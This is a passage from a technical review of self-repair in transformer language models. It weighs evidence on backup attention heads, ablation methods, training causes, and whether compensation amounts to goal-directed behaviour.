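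Later experiments on language models have the same limit. In a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues, cited in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), models kept 72% to 95% of their predictions after the researchers deleted or swapped middle layers. Tolerance to swapping suggests that neighbouring layers don't depend on a strict order, as one would expect if each slightly improves a shared guess. But an unchanged prediction doesn't show whether any later layer compensated.

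*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also starts from the idea that layers refine a guess, so running some of them more than once might refine it further. The researchers repeatedly apply a chosen range of layers to the same state without retraining the model. They blend the states from these repeated steps to keep the process stable, which suggests that a layer can't keep improving the guess indefinitely.

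*Is One Layer Enough?* also cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. This adds little to the case, because Rushing and Nanda had already used the hypothesis to explain self-repair. The evidence has to come from findings that don't involve removing anything, such as the self-repressing heads.

### Recovery from damaged text

Models can also recover when the damage is in the text. Garg and Beck tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. They deleted words, replaced them with words like "the" and "of", inserted irrelevant sentences or scrambled letters, as in "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly by rubbing tehm". The models often still answered correctly, though less often as the damage increased.

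To study this in a simpler setting, Garg and Beck trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue lists of numbers such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training lists were all intact. In the tests, they overwrote 10% to 90% of the numbers, but never the last one, and checked whether each model still predicted the right next number.

They then ablated heads in the larger of these models, which has ten layers of eight heads. Each ablated head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions instead of selecting particular ones. The researchers ablated heads in one layer at a time and averaged the accuracy over all ten layers. The table shows the results for lists in which they replaced some numbers with zeros.

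| Numbers overwritten | No heads ablated | Four heads | Six heads | All eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Garg and Beck conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a single layer. The averages support this for lists with little damage. If one layer had been essential, ablating it would have lowered the average in the top row to about 85%. The averages don't rule out a layer that matters moderately. With 30% of the numbers overwritten, the drop from 67% to 65% could come from a single layer whose ablation caused a drop of 20 percentage points.

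These results are also weak evidence for the cue account. Garg and Beck didn't report whether later heads changed their contributions after an ablation, so the other heads may already have been doing enough. The model also has many chances to recover, because a list that always rises by two repeats the same step dozens of times, and the model can learn the step from any intact stretch.

Successful recovery doesn't look much like gradual error correction either. Garg and Beck compared the small model's internal state at the last position with its state on the intact list. When the model got the answer right, the cosine similarity between the two states was about 0.95 throughout the layers. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. In the successful runs, the error seems never to have become large, whereas under iterative inference we would expect a larger error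 that shrinks from layer to layer.

Training on ordinary text also prepares a language model more directly for damaged text than for damaged components. The text contains misspellings and missing words, so training rewards the model for predicting well despite them, but the text doesn't expose the model to the loss of an attention head. McGrath and colleagues remark that it looks like a waste of parameters for a model to be robust to damage that will never occur in use.

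Garg and Beck's small models fall between these cases. Their training included no damaged lists, but it used a dropout rate of 0.1, which could have made the models more tolerant of ablation.

### Jobs that a later head can't take over

Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against their hypothesis. Models may not repair the loss of induction heads, and the same seems true of previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs are so basic that models must do them on every prompt and have particular heads for them.

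Other jobs have to happen in a fixed order. The heads that steer GPT-2 small's name movers away from "John" must act after earlier heads have detected the repeated name and before the name movers act. A head in the last layer could read a leftover cue for this job, but its output would come too late to help. If the cue account is right, repair should therefore be greatest at the last step of a computation and weaker at earlier steps.

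If researchers can use these exceptions to dismiss any job without a backup as too basic or too complex, the hypothesis doesn't predict which heads have backups. To get a prediction from it, they would need to classify the jobs before running the ablations.

The evidence for the exceptions is also thin. Previous-token heads work mainly by supplying other heads with information, so they have little direct effect for Rushing and Nanda's formula to measure. Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct effects are less informative for components further from the output, and that this is why every compensating component found before their own study was in a late layer. Researchers may have missed repair in earlier layers because they relied on direct effects to measure it.

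Gong and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on direct effects. They ablated a group of heads, held one remaining head at its clean output, and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this for name movers, induction heads, heads that detect repeated tokens and the heads that steer attention away from "John". They then compared two rankings of the heads, one by how much importance each gained after the ablation and the other by how much it contributed to the repair. The rankings agreed in 11 of 12 tests and, on average, for all four kinds of head, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. This suggests that some repair occurs outside name moving, but doesn't show how much.

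### Where fixed opposition predicts something else

Neither the cue account nor the fixed-opposition account requires a part that monitors for damage, and for some heads the two may describe the same behaviour. The name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to "Mary", so these heads support the name less as the upstream signal rises. If their support falls at a fixed rate, they are counterweights by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. On the cue account, the "own" part of a backup head's contribution would come from its ability to find and copy the name independently.

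The accounts differ over where the recovered support comes from. If a component only opposes the name movers, removing them can at most bring its contribution back to zero. But the eight backup heads already supported the right name on balance before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and they supported it more afterwards. That increase is hard to explain unless some of them get the name from the text by another route.

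They also differ over what should happen if researchers strengthen the name movers instead of ablating them. If a backup head responds to a leftover cue, it should become inactive once the cue is gone, and further strengthening should change nothing. If it opposes the signal at a fixed rate, its contribution should keep falling and eventually turn negative. The self-repressing head in GPT-2 medium looks more like fixed opposition, since its contribution fell in proportion to what Rushing and Nanda added, even at several times its normal output, but this is evidence from only one head responding to itself.

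The existing dose experiment can't answer the question for backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues varied only the part of the name movers' signal that differs between two paired prompts, and left in place what the name movers write on both. A signal that a name has been moved would be the same on both prompts, so it would stay in the stream at every dose. On the cue account, backup heads would then do nothing even when the name movers favour the wrong name. This could be why heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, although Wang and colleagues had seen both heads respond to ablation of the name movers.

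A better test would scale the name movers' whole output gradually, from zero to about twice its normal strength, and record what each backup head does. Researchers would also have to find the signal that switches the backup heads on. McGrath and colleagues listed what these heads respond to as an open question in 2023, and nobody seems to have isolated such a signal.

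## Did training select for self-repair?

The cue and fixed-opposition accounts describe what later components respond to after an ablation, but they don't explain why training produced weights that respond this way. Robustness to ablation puzzled McGrath and colleagues because it looked like a waste of parameters. They drew on the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 distinguished what a behaviour is good for from how it develops. Self-repair might have been useful during training even if it is useless to a finished model.

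The puzzle depends on two assumptions, that self-repair takes up extra parameters and that only damage could have rewarded it. Both may be wrong.

### Dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose dropout switched off a name mover at some training step and a later head supplied the name instead. The prediction error would be smaller, and the update would strengthen whatever made the later head supply the name. Over many steps, standing in for the name mover could become the later head's selected function.

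But dropout usually zeroes scattered entries of a layer's output, which disturbs a head's contribution without eliminating it. Many transformers also apply dropout to attention weights, which comes closer to an ablation, since a name mover can't copy "Mary" if dropout has zeroed its attention to that name. At a rate of 10%, each name mover would lose this attention in one case out of ten, but all three would lose it together in only one case out of a thousand. Training would therefore expose the model to the loss of one name mover far more often than to the loss of all three, the case Wang and colleagues tested.

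A model can also become robust to dropout without developing backups, by spreading a job over many heads that always contribute. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) trained translation models while randomly removing whole attention heads. These models were more robust than ordinary ones when some of their heads were later pruned. But the training had also made them less dependent on a few dominant heads. That alone would reduce the damage from losing a head, even if the remaining heads kept doing exactly what they did before.

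Dropout would favour a backup head that normally does little only if too much support for a name also raises the loss. In that case, a head that always added support would push the total too high when nothing was missing, while a head that responded to a shortfall would keep the total roughly constant.

McGrath and colleagues say that self-repair in Chinchilla 7B disproves the dropout hypothesis, because DeepMind trained the model without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random. The result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small, the model Wang and colleagues were guessing about.

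One of Wang's co-authors has remarked informally that GPT-Neo, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small and was apparently trained without dropout, also seems to have some backup heads. Compensation looked weaker in GPT-Neo, which would fit the idea that dropout strengthens self-repair without being its only cause. But the two models also learned from different text, so this is weak evidence at most. Dropout may also prevent some kinds of compensation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason why GPT-2 and Phi lack the corrections between adjacent layers that other models acquire in pretraining.

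### Damage caused by training itself

McGrath and colleagues suggest that "natural dropout" could play the role of ordinary dropout, though they stress that this is conjecture. Gradient descent updates all the model's weights at once, based on a small sample of text. If an update occasionally broke a component, a model with heads that could cover for it would make smaller errors. Training would then favor backups even without anyone deliberately switching components off.

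Some components stop performing their functions during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints saved along the way to follow Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which predicted the next item in sequences such as the days of the week, lost this ability towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

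Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that self-repair contributed to this stability, but they didn't test it. The second head might also have taken over first, and the original one then faded because it no longer improved predictions. Most of the saved copies are 1,000 updates apart, so even a change that looks sudden may have taken hundreds of updates, which could be long enough for other heads to learn the job gradually. Natural dropout can reward self-repair within a forward pass only if a component fails faster than that, before the other weights have had time to adapt.

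Researchers could test this on the saved copies by ablating head 4.6 in the last copy in which it still moves names. If the heads that later replaced it already respond to the ablation, self-repair may have reduced the effect of losing it. If they don't, they must have learned to move names afterwards.

### Self-repair without damage in training

Self-repair could also develop in a model that never lost a component during training. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small are the clearest example. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Suppose the name the model favours is right in 90% of similar sentences and the other name is right in the remaining 10%. If the model gives the favoured name a probability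 of 99%, its average loss is 0.47. If it gives that name 90%, its average loss is 0.33.

A head that limits overconfidence should suppress a name most when earlier components strongly favour it. Ordinary text contains cases of both strong and weak support, so training can produce this behaviour without any ablations. The weaker suppression after an ablation then requires no extra parameters, so we don't need to explain why training would waste parameters on self-repair in these heads.

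Tigges and colleagues found that suppression heads are also useful in Pythia models, where they help identify the indirect object by lowering the wrong name's logit rather than the right one's. These heads developed at roughly the same stage of training as the name movers.

The evidence on backup heads is less clear. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on sentences about people like Mary and John. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a regular name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative heads also became stronger. The change in head 10.10 suggests that it was already a weak name mover, not a part that training had reserved for when other heads fail. But further training can also change what a head does, so the experiment can't show why this one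 originally developed.

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another possible cause, without explaining how it would work. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and interfere. Later components might learn to cancel some of this interference and then cancel less when an ablation removes its source, though this is so far only a suggestion.

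### When compensation appears

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) tracked compensation during training and asked which kinds of data produce it. They first trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 16 segments. In the hierarchical version, a hidden variable influenced every segment, so a model could predict certain tokens better by combining evidence from several segments, as a reader might infer a document's topic from several paragraphs. The flat version had no such variable, so earlier segments did not help the model predict later ones.

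The researchers trained ten pairs of models. At intervals during training, they switched off single heads and measured how much more strongly later layers favoured the right token. This compensation was substantial in the hierarchical models and close to zero in the flat ones. When they switched off whole layers instead, the difference between the hierarchical and flat models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

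These results favour the by-product view. The researchers varied the structure of the data but not the amount of damage, and their listed training settings don't include dropout. Natural dropout can't easily explain the difference, since both kinds of model went through the same training procedure. However, carrying information between segments doesn't help a model with flat sequences, so removing a head that could do this may leave nothing to repair. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchical data is absolutely necessary for the Hydra effect, but a comparison with a few flat data sets can't establish that.

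They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose that several components estimate the same hidden variable from different parts of a text, and that each further estimate adds less than the one before. Removing one component should then do little harm. Their theorem goes further and states that, on average, the right token's logit is at least as high without the component as with it. The proof assumes that the component's contribution averages out to about zero, given the hidden variable and the contributions of the rest of the model. But a component that supplies evidence for the right answer would normally push towards it on average. The theorem's conclusion also conflicts with the partial repair that most ablation studies find.

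Rohweder and colleagues then compared three larger models. They trained one with 17 million parameters on an artificial grammar that nests sentences in paragraphs and paragraphs in sections. They trained another of the same design on sequences in which each token depends only on the few before it. The third was OLMo-1B, which its developers had trained on natural language and saved at many stages of training. The researchers ablated one layer at a time and measured how the next layer responded.

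Two of the three models showed compensation, but the one trained on short-range sequences did not. In those two, compensation appeared in the deeper layers very early in training and was concentrated in the middle layers by the end. This early appearance leaves little time for a model to have developed backup capacity through repeated disruptions. But early updates may also be the most disruptive, so the timing doesn't rule out natural dropout. The measurements also can't show whether the next layer took over a function or only opposed the answer less, and the early and late compensation may have different causes.

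### From training history to selected function

Training produces by-products as well as behaviour that reduces a model's errors, so a model's learning to compensate doesn't show that training selected for compensation. If the negative heads developed because hedging lowers the loss, their response to ablation is a by-product of the hedging.

Usefulness after training also doesn't show that training selected for self-repair. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls redundancy among heads "functional rather than wasteful" because it lets models keep working when components fail or are removed. Engineers do benefit from this. In one case the paper describes, they pruned a translation model until it needed only 21% of its attention parameters. But they did this after training, so the benefit can't explain why the spare heads developed.

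Training could, however, select for compensation without breaking any component. It could strengthen a later head because that head helps when a name mover responds weakly to an unusual name or a long sentence. An ablation would then be an extreme case of the same problem, but the model's response to it might still be accidental. As Rushing and Nanda point out, an ablation can create internal states that no text could produce, and training can't have selected a response to states that never occurred.

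Researchers could test whether damage during training selects for self-repair by training models on the same data, in the same order and from the same starting weights. The models would differ only in whether they were trained with no dropout, ordinary dropout or random removal of whole heads. The researchers would then have to measure how later components change their outputs after an ablation. Comparing how well the models tolerate ablation wouldn't be enough, because spreading work evenly across components also increases tolerance.

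The case for selection would be strong if backups developed only in models that lost components during training, and if they reduced prediction errors when components were missing. Researchers could test the second condition by removing components, holding the backups at the outputs they produce in the intact model, and seeing whether the errors grew. They could also stop removing components halfway through training. If compensating for lost heads maintains the backups, they should then weaken or take on other functions. If they stayed the same, some other benefit might be maintaining them, or there might be no pressure on their weights to change.

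No published study seems to have made this comparison. Even a clear positive result would apply only to models whose training included such damage. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so researchers would still need to show that its components sometimes failed or contributed too little during training, and that later components developed their response because it helped in those cases.

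## Does the response track the outcome?

Whether compensation has a goal depends on what the model does now, not on whether training selected for it. A response that aims at an outcome should depend on that outcome. For a backup head, the outcome would be the model's answer, which the head cannot receive as input.

### Responding without seeing the result

A backup head responds to the outputs of earlier components rather than to the final logits, which don't exist until the last layer has finished. Engineers call this feedforward control. A heating system with a sensor on the outside wall works this way. It heats more on cold days, but it doesn't adjust if someone opens a window, because it doesn't measure the room's temperature.

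Feedforward and feedback control can produce different amounts of repair. Suppose that an ablation removes some support for the right name, and that later components respond with a gain g. Under feedforward control they respond to the whole loss and restore a share g of it, and g can be greater than 1. In a simple feedback loop, the response is proportional to the loss that still remains, and the loop settles at

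restored share = g / (1 + g)

This is always below 1. With a gain of 4, for example, the loop restores 80% of the loss.

Partial repair is the usual finding, and it fits both kinds of control. Overcorrection is harder to explain by feedback. When Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in Pythia-1B, the response exceeded the loss on average. A feedback loop can overshoot at first, but it would then counteract the excess, and here the excess was still present at the end of the forward pass.

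The closest thing to feedback within a forward pass is a chain of different heads. In GPT-2 small, head 11.10 suppresses a word less if head 10.7 has already suppressed it, so 11.10 responds to 10.7's effect. But layer 11 is the last layer, so no later head can correct 11.10. Rushing and Nanda created an artificial loop by feeding heads their own output, and some heads then contributed less. Those heads might act as regulators in a real loop, but a head never reads its own output within a normal pass.

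Because the response lacks feedback, it isn't what Rosenblueth and colleagues call teleological behaviour, but it could still be purposeful. They counted a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful even though the frog can't correct the strike once it has started.

### Which kinds of damage produce a response

A system that acts to preserve an outcome should compensate for any disruption to it. Compensation occurs under zero, mean and resample ablation, and under the trained change to many layers that Ahmad and colleagues tested. They take this to mean that the response follows the upstream signal regardless of how that signal is disrupted.

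A control by Gong and colleagues helps separate responses to the signal from responses to the outcome. When they removed other heads whose loss did about as much damage as losing the name movers, the backup heads didn't gain more importance than the remaining heads did. If the backup heads' purpose were to preserve the correct name, they should have responded to both kinds of damage. Other heads might have compensated instead, but that would still mean the backup heads don't preserve the correct name in general.

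The heads that seem to have no backup, such as induction heads, are weaker evidence against a goal, because an animal can have a goal and still be unable to compensate for an injury, as when a dung beetle loses its front legs.

Later components may restore harmful contributions as well as useful ones. When researchers ablate a head that lowers the correct token's logit, Rushing and Nanda expect later components to undo part of the improvement. That would fit a goal of preserving the original answer, but not a goal of producing the right one. However, a component that offsets a fixed share of its input would behave the same way without any goal.

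Existing studies are poorly suited to distinguishing these possibilities. Ahmad and colleagues kept only statements that the model classified correctly, so the model's original answer is always the right one in their data. McGrath and colleagues tracked whichever token the intact model ranked first. Researchers would learn more by repeating these measurements on prompts that the model gets wrong and scoring the wrong and right answers separately.

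### What a goal adds to the prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's criterion into a quantitative measure. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues the outcome helps us predict its behaviour better than chance.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who considers both directions equally likely gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes goes the wrong way gives them an average of −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. The second observer avoids other assumptions by expecting the most random behaviour that still reaches the cheese 80% of the time.

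A component could score well on this measure without having much of a goal. If it reliably supports the right name, assuming that it pursues that name will predict its behavior better than chance, even if it only follows a simple rule. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that a system that always avoids an outcome scores as high as one that always achieves it, so the heads that suppress "Mary" could score as well as the heads that promote it.

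For self-repair, it is fairer to compare the fixed coefficients with the assumption that a unit is trying to save the verdict. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, the coefficients predict how much each unit will contribute at doses not used in the fit. The assumption predicts only the direction of the change, and gets it wrong for the 16 relays, which add to the damage. The coefficients have an advantage because the researchers fitted them separately for each unit, but the assumption still adds no correct predictions to theirs.

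Attributing a goal to a response would be useful if it helped us predict when the response should stop. Russell's overturned beetle stops struggling once it has something to cling to, and a head that pursues the right name should likewise stop compensating once another source supplies the missing support for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues came close to testing this when they let later heads read the effect of ablating the name movers, except for the part that directly raises or lowers the logit of "Mary". Judged by that part alone, the name had lost no support, yet most backup heads shifted their attention almost as much as when they read the full effect.

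The two negative heads, which oppose the answer, track support for it best. The experiment does not rule out that backup heads read the model's progress from another part of the residual stream.

### Why a fixed coefficient doesn't rule out a purpose

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is "the passive release of a pre-existing coupling", not a dynamic, reactive process. For the units that follow their law, this is good evidence against recruitment on demand, the idea that a component does nothing until damage activates it. It doesn't rule out that these units have a purpose.

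A thermostat's rule is fixed too. Consider a heater whose output is proportional to how far the room is below a target temperature:

heat = k × (target − temperature) = k × target − k × temperature

The heater's rule is a constant, k × target, plus a negative slope, −k, times the signal. The dose law for a counterweight has the same form, with "own" as the constant and γ as the slope. The heater's rule doesn't change when someone opens a window, so if a fixed coefficient ruled out a purpose, the heater couldn't have one.

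The coefficient isn't evidence for a purpose either. A stretched spring pulls back with a force proportional to the stretch, and hardly anyone thinks a spring has a goal. A straight line with a negative slope is compatible with a regulator, a spring or a useful side effect.

The heater changes the signal it reads, because its heat raises the temperature and moves the room towards the target. A counterweight can't change the dose, because the core neurons come before it. Suppose that a counterweight has an "own" value of 2 and a slope of −2, so that it contributes nothing at dose +1, the clean run. Its response at other doses does nothing to bring the dose back to +1, so +1 is just the dose at which its contribution happens to be zero, not a target.

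### Reversing what a head does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider.

Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction on a quarter of its moves. If the experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will start going left. If they move the cheese in a single trial without warning, the mouse can't adapt, and that doesn't count against its being an agent.

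The corresponding experiment for a backup head is to multiply its output by −1 before it reaches any later component, so that whatever the head adds in favour of "Mary" counts against "Mary". Researchers would ablate the name movers and see whether the head stops promoting "Mary".

The result is certain in advance because the reversal happens after the head has computed its output. The head receives the same input as before, so it attends to "Mary" and writes the same vector. Its weights stay fixed between passes, so repeating the prompt a thousand times would not change its response, and by this definition the head is not an agent.

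An existing thermostat also fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. So anyone who thinks a thermostat has a goal can accept the result for backup heads and still think those heads have one. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat together with its designers does pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They treat AI systems the same way, usually counting the training process as the agent rather than the fixed policy it produces.

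Retraining would let the reversal affect the head. If researchers kept the multiplication by −1 in place and trained the model further, the gradient reaching the head would change sign. Updates would then tend to make the head lower the names it used to raise, and the multiplication would turn this back into support for the right name.

Even if that happened, it would show only that training adapts heads to whatever reduces prediction error. A backup head that sometimes moves names on ordinary text would adapt for that reason alone. To test whether compensation matters, researchers would have to reverse the head's output from the start of training, but only when the name movers contribute little. If the head still learned to promote the name in those cases, the benefit of doing so couldn't be what produced the response. The experiment would be awkward because researchers would have to track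 which heads were moving names throughout training.

MacDermott and colleagues object that this approach gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that someone must decide by hand which variables belong to a system's rule and which to a single episode. This is easy for an attention head, because its weights are its rule and its activations change with each text. It is harder for a whole language model, because earlier text can change how the model treats later text. When a model writes a long answer, each token it produces becomes part of its input, which creates a feedback loop that doesn't exist within a single pass.

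### Recovery while a model writes

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a kind of recovery that uses this loop. They asked models to explain something and applied activation steering, adding a direction for an unrelated topic to the residual stream at every generated token. They took the directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

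In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A separate judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to optics because the steering had continued.

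Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8% of all answers. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials. The count includes only restarts that the model announced in words, so it may miss unannounced recoveries.

To test what triggers a restart, researchers had an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue the steered model's off-topic openings. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. The model is responding to its own earlier output, which is a kind of feedback that the backup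 heads lack.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model stays on topic after correcting itself merely because it has on-topic text to continue. They scored three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes for relevance. Text with no earlier text to build on averaged 8.7, text that followed an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction averaged 30.4, and text that followed the correction itself averaged 54.5.

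They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may explain some of the rest, or the correction may activate other internal mechanisms. Selection could also contribute, because they included only episodes in which the second attempt was better and didn't apply that condition to the comparison texts.

Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to the restarts. The researchers found 26 features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic answers. When they set these features to zero during steering, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Disabling random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful recoveries. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and the researchers don't claim to have found a circuit that monitors the answer.

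Verbally restarting an answer is also weak evidence of a goal by itself, because a model can learn the form of self-correction without getting better at returning to the question. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed.

### A model that repaired a copy of itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) give a much clearer example of goal-directed repair in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They damaged layer 30 of a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, by overwriting eight rows of the matrix that produces the MLP layer's output. The replacement values were random numbers with a spread 200 times that of the original weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems, compared with 58.5% for the original.

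The undamaged model's task was to repair corrupt values in the copy without information about which values were corrupt. It could write code to read and change the copy's weights, and could run the copy up to 20 times, but the researchers blocked any further training.

The model first tried editing the earliest layers, but this didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model tried capping the weights at five times the median, but dropped that edit because more answers ran out of tokens. A cap of 15 times the median worked better. The model applied it to the damaged matrix and, unnecessarily, to 19 others.

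| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Cap on all 20 matrices (the model's repair) | 33.0% |
| Cap on the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Cap on the other 19 matrices only | 0.5% |

The model found the right matrix, but its extra edits prevented much of the possible recovery. The repair restored the copy's abilities even though the new weights in the damaged rows had essentially no correlation with the original ones, which the model never saw. The repair also worked on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on math problems in text.

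This meets several criteria that backup heads fail. The model measured the results of its edits, dropped those that made things worse and tried other means to the same end. It could detect when an edit had the opposite of its intended effect and do something else, which a backup head can't do if someone reverses its output.

The evidence comes from a single repair session, though, and such extreme values are easy to find with a simple statistic. Versions of the model with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters all failed to repair similar damage to their own copies. The 9-billion-parameter model printed a figure that made the damaged matrix stand out, but didn't act on it.

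Weaker damage had little effect on accuracy. On 24 easy problems, the original model answered correctly 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% with noise of 20 times the normal spread in the same rows and 66.7% with noise of 60 times. Fan and colleagues didn't measure whether later components changed their contributions, so this tolerance may or may not involve self-repair.

An undamaged model did all the reasoning and the damaged copy repaired nothing, so the repair was more like surgery than the injured animal's recovery they compare it to. The researchers also supplied the goal, because they instructed the model to find the damage and repair it. In Goertzel's terms, the prompt stored the goal, and nobody deleted it to test whether the model would keep looking for the damage.

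## What self-repair means for research by ablation

Researchers often infer that a component matters if the model performs worse when it is ablated, and that it doesn't matter if performance stays the same. Self-repair makes the second inference unsafe, whatever its cause. An ablation shows how the rest of the model performs without a component, which can be a poor guide to what the component does when present.

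### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose that heads A and B can each supply the right name, and that its logit is 5 points higher when at least one of them does. Removing either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, because the other is enough, but removing both lowers it by 5 points. Researchers who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, and if they then deleted both, the model could no longer do the task.

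A model could produce these results in two ways. Both heads might supply the name on every run, and a later component might need only one copy. Or A might supply the name while its output keeps B inactive, so that B supplies the name only when A is ablated.

| Heads removed | Cost in logits | B, if both heads always act | B, if A keeps it inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | supplies the name | inactive |
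| A | 0 | supplies the name | starts to supply the name |
| B | 0 | removed | removed |
| A and B | 5 | removed | removed |

The costs are identical, but B responds to the loss of A only in the last column, so only that model repairs itself.

Philosophers who study causation have long discussed both patterns. In overdetermination, two rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. In pre-emption, one person's rock breaks the window while a second person stands by, ready to throw if the first one misses. In both cases the window would have broken even without the first rock, so we can't test whether that rock was a cause by asking only what would have happened without it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) expect both patterns to be frequent in neural networks because redundancy is common there.

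McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether the layer that produces an answer in the intact network is responsible for it, or the layers that compensate after an ablation. They suggest that actual causality, a framework associated with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, may help, but they don't apply it.

One common way to deal with pre-emption is to hold the backup fixed. If the first person had not thrown and the second still had not, the window would not have broken, so the first rock broke it. The equivalent experiment is to ablate A while holding B at its inactive, clean output, which removes the full 5 points. Researchers do something similar whenever they measure a direct effect.

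Holding later components fixed is misleading if they were already cancelling the signal. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 5. Removing A while holding the neuron at −5 lowers the logit by 5, so A appears to have been raising the logit even though the neuron cancelled its contribution. Researchers therefore need to know how a later component behaves before deciding whether to hold it fixed.

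### Three questions in one

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is still important if the rest of the model fully compensates for its loss. The question is hard because "important" can mean several things. A researcher may want to know what the component does in the intact model, whether the model needs it, or what would replace it. In the pre-emption case, A supplies the name, the model doesn't need A, and B would replace it. These answers don't conflict, but no single experiment provides all of them.

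GPT-2 small behaves much like the two-head example. Removing the three name movers reduced the 2.57-logit gap between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, and Gong and colleagues found that removing the eight backup heads instead reduced it by 0.30. Removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate reductions. About half of the gap still remained, so the model has other ways of finding the name.

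The order of removal can also determine what researchers find. Some searches delete components one at a time and make a deletion permanent if it does no harm. Such a search keeps B if it tests A first, and keeps A if it tests B first. Both resulting circuits work, but in the pre-emption case the circuit with B describes a computation that the intact model doesn't perform.

### Is it enough to find the right components?

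Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for circuit research than it seems. Researchers can find a circuit without knowing each component's exact effect, because they only need to decide which components belong to it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest. If ablating one of them would lower performance by 2 logits without repair, and ablating most others would lower it by less than 0.05, then 70% repair reduces the measured drop to 0.6 and the component still stands out. McGrath and colleagues likewise note that automated searches can still detect some signal because compensation is typically incomplete.

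This reply depends on repair being partial, and Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that it can be complete or excessive on some narrow sets of prompts. Sentences about Mary and John are one such set. When Gupta and colleagues removed the main retrieval heads from the three smallest Pythia models they tested, the rest of the model compensated, on average, for more than was lost. That ablation would make the heads seem useless or slightly harmful. The researchers removed the heads as a group, so removing them one at a time might give different results. Still, researchers looking for a circuit usually choose a narrow task with one right answer, so the partial repair that Rushing and Nanda measured on ordinary text offers limited reassurance.

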